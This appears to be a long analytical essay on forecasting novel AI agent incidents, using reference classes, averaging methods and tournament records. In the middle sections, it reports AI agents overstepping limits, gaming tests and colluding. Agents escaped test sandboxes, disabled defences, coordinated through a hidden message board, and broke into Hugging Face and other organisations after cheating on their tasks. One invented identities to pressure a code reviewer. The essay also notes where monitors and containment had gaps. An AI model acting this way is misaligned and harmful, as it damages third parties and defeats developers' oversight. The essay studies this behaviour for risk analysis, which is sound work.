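Davidson did this too. In one example he gave equal weight to starting chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the 1 in 10 chance had 7% of the weight and the 1 in 1,000 chance had 56%. Updating the weights reduced his forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

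Growth in exposure weakens this effect. If exposure doubled every year, the three years without an incident would together contain less exposure than the coming year. With the same rates for the coming year, the forecast would fall only from 29% to about 22%.

#### Arithmetic or geometric averages

The choice of average can affect the forecast more than any single reference class. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of reference classes for the chance that AI smarter than people would cause human extinction. For the group based on what happens to other species when a much more capable one appears, the arithmetic mean of the 50-year estimates was 6.69%, and the geometric mean was 0.524%, about 13 times lower. Across all groups, the arithmetic mean was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.032%, more than 100 times lower.

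The estimates for species ranged from zero to 67%. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff divided that share by eight to get 6.25%, because there are eight living species of great ape and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primates instead gives 0.11%. All three numbers come from the same extinctions, and the forecaster has to decide whether to treat humans as the whole class or as one species in a larger one.

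His geometric averages use odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the three chances of 59.3%, 25.9% and 2.0%, the forecaster multiplies the odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 18%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 29%.

A geometric mean is very sensitive to small numbers. If the lowest chance were 0.02% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, from 29% to 28%, but the geometric mean would fall from 18% to 4.5%. A single zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate. His geometric means therefore depend partly on the smallest non-zero estimate.

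The arithmetic mean is usually better than the geometric mean for combining comparison classes. If exactly one class is the right guide and the forecaster doesn't know which, the laws of probability require a weighted average of the classes' estimates. Reweighting the classes after years without an incident relies on the same reasoning. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's guesses about the same evidence, where an extreme guess may just be one person's mistake.

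Forecasters have to choose the weights for whichever average they use. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species group, followed by known threats of extinction, such as asteroids. He reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated each other. He admits these were judgment calls, and published his spreadsheet so readers could try their own weights.

Averaging is only correct for alternative estimates of the same thing. When an incident can happen in two separate ways, the forecaster should add their rates. If criminals release 0.2 AI worms a year and accidents cause another 0.1, the total is 0.3 a year, and averaging the two rates would give 0.15, half the total.

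### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

Some people need to know how often to expect surprises in general. An insurer, for example, may want the chance that the next agent incident will be of any kind not seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all cases

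To see why this works, suppose one case is picked at random from a list of 200. It would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199 exactly when its kind appears nowhere else in the list. If 12 cases are the only ones of their kind, the chance of a surprise is about 12/200, or 6%.

The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is the share of past incidents that are the only one of their kind, so it depends on how the forecaster sorts them. Four break-ins by AI agents are on record, one involving OpenAI's models and three involving Anthropic's. If they all count as "an agent broke into someone else's system", no kind appears just once and the estimate is 0%. Sorting them by developer gives one kind seen once (OpenAI's), so the estimate is 25%. Sorting them by victim gives 100% if all the victims were different. None of these estimates is wrong, but they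 are for different events (a new type of incident, a new developer or a new victim), so the forecaster has to fix the categories before counting.

With a sensible classification and a few hundred cases, the method could still help estimate what fraction of future incidents will be of a new kind, which the incident databases leave open. If the fraction is 6% and there are 100 incidents next year, at least one will almost certainly be of a new kind. Most of these will probably be minor, though, and the estimate doesn't give the probability of any particular one. It also assumes that next year's incidents will resemble past ones. When agents gain a new ability, such as finding flaws in software, the true chance of a new kind of incident is probably higher than the formula gives.

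### A forecast for the self-replication question

The Metaculus question is whether an AI system will copy itself onto at least 50 devices, without continued human control, before 2030. As of December 2026, about three years remain. The forecast needs one rate for deliberate releases and another for accidents.

For deliberate releases, the best starting point is the seven or so waves of package worms in the year to September 2026, because the question has no damage threshold. None of these worms met the question's conditions, so the forecaster has to guess what share of future ones will. A reasonable high estimate is a quarter, which assumes attackers quickly adopt AI worms that can find new flaws by themselves. The share could also be as low as 1 in 100, because a short script spreads faster than a large AI model and is enough for stealing passwords. The geometric mean of these estimates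 is 1 in 20.

For accidents, we can apply the per-company rates from the trading and reactor records to 10,000 companies whose agents have enough access to do serious damage. This gives about 0.65 serious failures a year at the recent reactor rate, 5 at the trading rate and 10 at the early reactor rate. Only a small share of these would involve an agent copying itself widely. Nobody has data on that share, so the three scenarios below use 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

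| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms a year × share that qualify | 7 × 1/100 = 0.07 | 7 × 1/20 = 0.35 | 7 × 1/4 = 1.75 |
| Agent failures a year × share that qualify | 0.65 × 1/1,000 = 0.0007 | 5 × 1/100 = 0.05 | 10 × 1/10 = 1.0 |
| Total rate per year | 0.07 | 0.40 | 2.75 |
| Chance of one quiet year | 93% | 67% | 6% |
| Weight after one quiet year | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Chance in three years, steady rate | 19% | 70% | over 99% |
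| Chance in three years, rate doubling each year | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

The three scenarios start with equal weights. No qualifying outbreak seems to have occurred in the past year, which nearly rules out the high scenario and moves most of its weight to the low one. With the new weights, the chance of an outbreak before 2030 is 43% if the rate stays steady.

The rate may well rise as agents become more common. If it doubles each year, the next three years will have 2, 4 and 8 times the past year's rate, and the chance is 79%. But costly worms became rarer after 2004 while the internet kept growing, so risk may not grow with exposure. Giving equal weight to a steady rate and a doubling one produces a forecast of about 61%.

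The range is very wide. If the low scenario is right and the rate stays steady, the chance is 19%. If the middle scenario is right and the rate doubles, it is over 99%. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the calculation | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Rate stays steady | 43% |
| Rate doubles each year | 79% |
| Rate grows 4.6 times a year | over 99% |
| Past quiet year ignored | 75% |
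| Qualifying worms twice as common in every scenario | 73% |
| Qualifying worms ten times rarer in every scenario | 36% |
| Only costly worms counted (0.15 a year instead of 7) | 30% |
| One outbreak in five never confirmed | 49% |

Growth affects the forecast most, followed by the number of worms that qualify. Many more could qualify if the question counts small programs that rely on a model in a distant data centre. Leaving out accidents changes the forecast by only about one percentage point, so it depends mostly on the worm record. Further research would therefore be more useful on the worm record than on the reactor figures.

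A forecaster could have reached a similar number without comparison classes. If exposure doubles each year and a = 1/2, the chance of a first event within three years is 1 − 2^(−1.5), or 65%. The two results are close partly by luck, because a = 1 would have given 88%. The comparison classes mainly help justify the number, and someone who disagrees can now point to the share of worms or the growth rate they would replace. Manifold's traders gave 82% in April 2025, with almost five years left.

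The calculation also leaves out what agents can already do. Evidence that current models can find vulnerable devices and install themselves on them would be a reason to move weight from the low scenario to the middle one, and repeated failures at those tasks would be a reason to move it the other way.

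## Revising the estimate with near misses and capability tests

Forecasters can raise or lower a rate borrowed from computer worms or nuclear reactors by using evidence about the agents themselves, which the borrowed rate lacks. Developers and government institutes now produce this evidence by testing what agents can do, and some of those tests have ended in near misses.

One way to revise the estimate is to multiply its odds. Suppose the comparison classes give a 9% chance of an incident within a year, or odds of about 1 to 10. A near miss then occurs, and the forecaster thinks it is three times as likely in a year with an incident as in a year without one. The odds rise to 3 to 10, or about 23%. The factor of three is a guess, and people who have just read about an alarming near miss tend to guess high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring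 AI with the "indications and warning" method, in which intelligence agencies list warning signs in advance. A forecaster who also writes down a factor for each sign in advance has less room to overreact when one appears.

### The four parts of an incident

The evidence is easier to weigh if the forecaster splits the event up. Before an agent can break into an outside organisation without instructions, it must be able to do so, it must try, it must have a way to reach a real target, and the safeguards must fail:

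P(incident) = P(capable) × P(tries) × P(can reach a target) × P(safeguards fail)

Each probability after the first should assume that the earlier conditions hold.

Capability is the easiest part to test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it by having models attack simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over a whole network, in attacks that AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards first to measure the most it can do. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can break into systems, but a poor guide to whether it would do so unasked.

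Researchers can test whether an agent is inclined to attack by giving it an ordinary goal, putting an obstacle in its way and recording what it does. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, ran such an experiment in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*. The agents received no instructions about security, only common encouragements such as "this task is urgent". After meeting obstacles such as "access denied" errors, agents disabled security defences and smuggled out company secrets. The experiment shows that agents sometimes choose to attack, but to estimate how often, researchers would need tasks that resemble ordinary work, where most obstacles are probably less tempting.

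Estimating opportunity mostly means counting how many agents can reach the internet, for how long and with which passwords. Developers can get this wrong. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had told its models they had no internet access in tests where they did.

Developers can test safeguards by running them on records of past misbehaviour, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI was not running the monitors on the tests involved in the incident. Coverage can matter as much as accuracy. If a monitor catches 95% of attacks in the runs it covers, but covers only half of all runs, it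 misses more than half of all attacks, assuming attacks are spread evenly across runs.

### When the parts share a cause

As with reactor safety systems, multiplying separate estimates of the parts can give far too low an answer. Suppose every agent is capable, and 1% of test runs combine an impossible task, an open internet connection and disabled safeguards. In those runs, the agent has a 50% chance of trying to attack outsiders, and the same chance of being able to reach a target and of getting past the safeguards. In all other runs, each chance is 1%.

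Averaged over all runs, each of the three chances is about 1.5%, and multiplying them gives one incident in about 300,000 runs. The true rate is one in 800, nearly 400 times higher, because almost every incident comes from the few runs where all the conditions are bad at once.

OpenAI's tests had this problem. Its models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require breaking into a piece of software. Before the incident, 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. OpenAI reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The models were also running without the usual safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. In a later OpenAI experiment, running the models with ChatGPT's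 instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Greater capability can also create opportunity, because an agent that is good at finding flaws may find one in its own test environment. A forecaster who assumes that a closed sandbox contains every model equally well will underestimate the risk from more capable ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

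The main model in the July 2026 incident was an internal OpenAI research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that connected its test environment to the internet. The trouble had started two months earlier, during training:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
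| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal system |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, but agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

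Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services.

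Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training of models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most had already found the right answers to their tasks by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had found them. Many kept attacking for days because of this mistake. A forecaster who asked only what an agent stood to gain would have considered such an attack very unlikely.

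#### Agents that pool their discoveries

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

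Cooperation on this scale breaks the assumption that agents fail independently. Suppose a break-in takes four steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out each step. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any one of them works out all four is about one in 83,000. If they share what they learn, only one agent has to work out each step, and the break-in is almost certain. Real steps are harder to divide up, and some of the 1,200 agents refused to take part. But testing one agent at a time could have found almost no risk in the same model.

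### What was known by 1 July

Outsiders had good evidence of capability before the attack. Epoch AI lists five independent benchmarks on which leading models had found flaws in real software or broken into realistic systems. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos built a web browser attack that was more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. Epoch AI published the list on 22 July, so a forecaster on 1 July might not have had all the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

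There had also been near misses. In April, a researcher told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). In May, METR published a report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

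OpenAI staff had stronger evidence. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. The staff who handled the outage in early July didn't know how important these observations were. They blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed the tests. An employee who knew about both the May observations and the July outage would have had good reason to expect another escape within weeks.

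Epoch AI argues that the test results made the capability foreseeable, but not the details. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, and nobody could have predicted which ones. Epoch AI treats the models' choice to attack a real company to cheat on a benchmark separately, and calls that choice a very important aspect of the incident. The argument is convincing for capability, but evidence about the choice was much weaker on 1 July, because METR's 44 incidents came without a count of how often agents had behaved properly.

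By 22 July AISI had publicised a closer parallel. AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible cybersecurity challenge, and the model responded by trying to get into the testing infrastructure, which set off an alarm.

Another near miss became public only on 20 July, when OpenAI described a separate model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused the model. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A near miss that ended because the agent gave up is less reassuring than one that a safeguard stopped, since the next model may be more persistent.

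### Forecasts registered before July

Several forecasts made before July covered similar events. The table converts three of them into a chance for the second half of 2026 by assuming a steady hazard rate:

| Forecast | Probability given | Implied chance, July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024: AI independently gains unauthorised access by the end of that month | 5% | 34% |
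| Manifold, April 2025: the same event before 2033 | 88% | 13% |
| Metaculus, July 2025: AI gets into systems outside its designated environment by the end of January 2027 | 25% | 9% |

The first row shows how poorly people forecast over short periods. The 29 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 5% chance in about three weeks, which implies a 56% chance in a year. Probably few of them believed that. Many people use 5% to mean "very unlikely", whatever the period. The other two forecasts are more believable, and both imply a chance of around 10% for the second half of 2026.

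Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a much larger harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far too small to count. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that the event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% to 18% chance by then.

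A prediction without a number is harder to score. In February 2026, William Marcellino predicted in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* that the year would bring "a massive cybersecurity incident", citing businesses' growing use of agents that trust one another. He was arguably right, depending on what "massive" means.

### What the comparison classes would have given

The question for 1 July is whether a developer's model would break into an outside organisation uninstructed before 2027. "Uninstructed" means that nobody told the model to attack that organisation, even if it had been told to hack something else. The models in these incidents were taking hacking tests. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) explained that developers had told them to hack something, and they hacked real companies instead of the test targets.

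The trading and reactor rates per system require a number of systems. If ten developers were testing models of this kind, half a year would contain five developer-years of exposure:

| Starting point | Rate | Chance before 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Costly worms | 0.15 a year | 7% |
| Trading failures at a single firm | 0.1 a year | 5% |
| Trading failures, per system | 1 in 2,000 system-years | 0.25% |
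| Early reactor accidents, per reactor | 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 0.5% |
| Nuclear accidents costing $20 million or more, per reactor | 1 in 330 reactor-years | 1.5% |
| No comparison class, exposure doubling every year | a = 1/2 or a = 1 | 16% or 29% |

Equal weights on worms, single-firm trading failures and early reactors give a forecast of about 4%. The event happened ten days later. This should change how much the forecaster trusts each class, though one surprise doesn't prove the forecast was wrong. The reweighting rule used earlier for quiet years cuts the weight on early reactors from a third to about 4%.

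The reactor rate was a poor predictor because reactor operators try to avoid accidents, while developers were asking their models to attack things. Accidents during dangerous tests, such as infections in virus laboratories, would have been a closer match. That class is easy to think of now, but few people would have put it first in June.

The near misses would have raised the estimate considerably. Analysts of reactor precursors add up the chances that each would have become an accident, and the same can be done roughly with METR's 44 incidents. If the incidents happened over about a year and had an average chance of 1 in 100 of becoming a break-in, the rate would be 0.44 break-ins a year, and the chance of one within half a year would be about 20%. If the average chance were 1 in 1,000, the half-year figure would be about 2%. The average is hard to judge because many of the 44 involved things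 like made-up results, which could hardly have led to a break-in.

The four parts give another estimate. The figures below are for at least one developer during the half-year:

| Part | Estimated separately | Assuming the earlier parts hold |
|---|---|---|
| A model is capable | 95% | 95% |
| It tries to attack an outsider | 75% | 75% |
| It can reach one | 50% | 70% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 80% |
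| All four | 18% | 40% |

The last column is higher because a capable, persistent model can find its own way out, and developers often turn off safeguards in the hardest tests. Hindsight has almost certainly affected these figures. Given the thin evidence on 1 July, someone could reasonably have put the second part at 20%, which would have given 11% in the last column. A careful forecaster might have ended up near 20%, about twice what the registered forecasts implied but still below 50% for an event that did happen.

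Anthropic later found that its earliest break-ins dated from April, so anyone who treated the record on 1 July as empty was wrong. Nobody knew this at the time, including Anthropic.

### The incidents that came to light afterwards

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

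The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison. The false belief also matters for estimating inclination, because an agent that attacks a company it thinks is simulated might not attack one it knows is real.

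Meta confirmed a similar incident on 6 August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*), bringing the number of known break-ins to at least five. Irregular, which ran the tests for both Meta and Anthropic, told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The News, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*).

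On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its own test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access open and the developers' filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss for a question about break-ins.

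The rate was 8% overall but varied a great deal between models. Of the ten runs, nine involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a single agent's sustained effort. Assuming independence gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the overall rate. The true uncertainty is wider, and the difference between the models may be partly chance.

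AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. Part of the gap exists because AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Most of the rest probably comes from AISI's set-up. Every agent had an open connection, and some instructions misled the agent into believing that it could only succeed by going outside the task. Neither rate applies to agents in ordinary businesses.

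### Why disclosures come in clusters

Three companies disclosed five break-ins between 21 July and 6 August, but extrapolating from those dates to more than 100 a year would probably overstate the rate. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement, and at least one had happened three months earlier. The first search of old records usually turns up a backlog that later searches won't.

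The companies' incidents also had common causes, because the companies were testing models of similar ability in similar ways at about the same time, and Meta and Anthropic used the same testing firm. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta's disclosure a week later is weaker evidence of a pattern than it seems, because it came from a fault already known.

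The number of separate events makes a large difference to the updated forecast. Take a gamma prior with a = 1/2 and two years of imaginary exposure, which gives a starting rate of 0.25 a year, close to what the registered forecasts imply. After one year of real exposure and k events, the estimated rate is (1/2 + k)/3:

| How the forecaster counts the past year | Events | Rate per year | Chance of at least one more next year |
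|---|---|---|---|
| No known incidents | 0 | 0.17 | 13% |
| One shared cause, poorly contained hacking tests | 1 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Two causes, OpenAI's software flaws and the fault at Irregular | 2 | 0.83 | 51% |
| Five break-ins | 5 | 1.83 | 79% |

Two is probably the best count for predicting how often a new fault will let models out. A forecast of how many organisations will suffer a break-in should use all five, with a wider range, because one fault can produce several victims. The first event causes the largest relative change in the estimated rate, tripling it.

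All of these figures assume that next year will be like the last. Irregular says it has no remaining open issues, and OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in tests of its most capable models. Those changes should lower the risk per run, but more runs and better models raise the total risk. On 26 August, OpenAI was slowly resuming some research under the new controls, while other work still needed upgrades. A few months without another incident would therefore partly reflect less activity.

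### What this does to the self-replication forecast

The earlier forecast gave a 61% chance that an AI system would copy itself onto 50 devices before 2030, but it did not account for what agents can already do. The agents at Hugging Face found new flaws, moved from server to server, and kept going for days without human direction. A self-copying agent would need to do all of these things, although the Hugging Face agents did not copy themselves in the sense the forecast question requires.

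Suppose this evidence is twice as likely under the middle and high scenarios as under the low one. The low scenario's weight drops from 56% to 39%, the middle one's rises from 40% to 56%, and the forecast rises to about 69%. If the evidence were five times as likely, the forecast would be about 78%. The change is modest because the low scenario already allowed for capable agents but assumed that few worm writers would bother to use them. A break-in by a developer's own model is only weak evidence about what criminals will choose.

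## How forecasting tournaments have done on events without precedent

A forecaster's probability for a new kind of incident may differ from one published by a crowd on a forecasting site or a panel of experts. How far the forecaster should move towards the published one depends on how well such groups have forecast events that had never happened before.

### The tournaments that identified superforecasters

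From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world politics. One early question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

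IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that their team's average scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

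That is strong evidence of skill, but only on events that IARPA's question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They kept to that range because IARPA wanted questions that were neither trivial nor hopeless. Whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013 qualified, but whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day would not have. Many first-of-their-kind incidents would fall below 10% over the few months that a typical question runs. Even the break-in at Hugging Face was near that cutoff, since the more believable forecasts registered beforehand implied a chance of around 10% for that half-year.

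Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge good statistical reasons to expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", although nobody knew how quickly. Part of the problem is that forecasters get little useful feedback on rare events. Someone who assigns a 1% probability to each of a hundred different disasters will probably see at most one or two of them happen, and would see much the same if the correct probability were 0.3%.

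### Taleb's objection and the reply

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that the size of a pandemic or war is what matters, and that yes-or-no questions leave the size out. It calls the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the argument into a formula. If X is the loss and K is the threshold in the question, then the expected loss from events above the threshold is:

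K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast gives only the first term. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance to an agent incident costing more than $1 billion, so the first term is $50 million. If larger losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, the second term adds $25 million. With an exponent of 1.1, it adds $500 million. An insurer would need to charge about seven times as much with the lower exponent, although the forecast is equally good in both cases. For the nuclear accident data, the second term is infinite.

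Small errors in a probability also lead to large errors in the estimated size of a loss. Few forecasters could claim to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, but with the exponent of 0.55 that researchers found for nuclear accidents, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 3.5 times the loss with a 2% chance.

Tetlock and colleagues replied that IARPA designed its tournaments to help intelligence analysts with short-term questions, not to measure the size of disasters. They also pointed out that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. Taleb and his co-authors had agreed that some warnings are frivolous, and nobody can separate those from the serious ones without judging how likely each disaster is. With better forecasters, a government can catch the same share of real threats while acting on fewer false ones. In a rough illustration based on the tournament data, a government that caught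 84% of real threats would also act on 50% of false ones if it used superforecasters, and 67% if it used ordinary forecasters.

The 2023 rejoinder called for proof that such gains matter in practice. Refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would probably not change what anyone did. Tetlock and colleagues gave a better example, asking what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

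Taleb's objection matters a great deal to an insurer pricing cover for agent failures, but much less to someone forecasting only whether something will happen, such as an AI system copying itself onto 50 devices. The concession about rare events is more damaging to such forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large test of forecasts about unfamiliar risks. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

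Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
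| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results were firsts of a sort, and the people with the best forecasting records did worst at predicting them. All four came from the rapid improvement of language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Both AI experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on benchmarks in an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

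The forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

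Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

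#### Why a no-change rule can win

Forecasters expected too little change in AI, yet they still scored worse than a rule of always predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change scores slightly better on each of those questions, and these small gains can outweigh a few very bad misses.

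Suppose 40 questions each ask whether something will change, and only four of the changes happen. A rule that gives every change a 5% chance has a Brier score of (36 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) ÷ 40, or 0.093. A forecaster who gives 30% to the four changes that happen and 25% to the 36 that don't has a score of (36 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.70²) ÷ 40, or 0.105. Lower scores are better, so the rule beats the forecaster, even though the forecaster gave the four changes that happened six times the probability that the rule did.

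So the success of the no-change rule is a reason to keep most forecasts low, but it doesn't show that the rule can pick out which new things will happen, since it gives them all the same low chance. The trend rule would be more useful for AI agents, whose abilities and numbers are growing, but it needs past values to extend. A forecaster can extend the trend in sandbox escapes or in the length of tasks that agents complete, but has no trend to extend for a kind of incident with no cases.

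The tournament's results also don't show whose long-term risk estimates to trust. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of risk by 2100, including the risk of an AI catastrophe, were all close to zero.

### COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine

There had been pandemics before January 2020, but nobody had seen this virus spread. On 28 January, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open opened the question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), asking for the total by 20 March. The World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases when the question opened. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, doubling about every 8.4 days on average.

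Superforecasters were very late to anticipate the spread of COVID-19. On 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases, and their forecast was unchanged two weeks later, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. On 13 March they gave that outcome a 13% chance and a total between 100,000 and 200,000 an 86% chance, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020).

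By then there were 125,288 cases, including about 7,000 new ones in the latest day. Eurasia Group noted that the current pace would lead to around 190,000 by 20 March, but that wider testing and further spread could easily push the total past 200,000. If the daily increase had grown by 10% a day, the total would have reached about 213,000. A straight-line trend is a poor guide to the spread of anything that copies itself, including self-copying AI agents.

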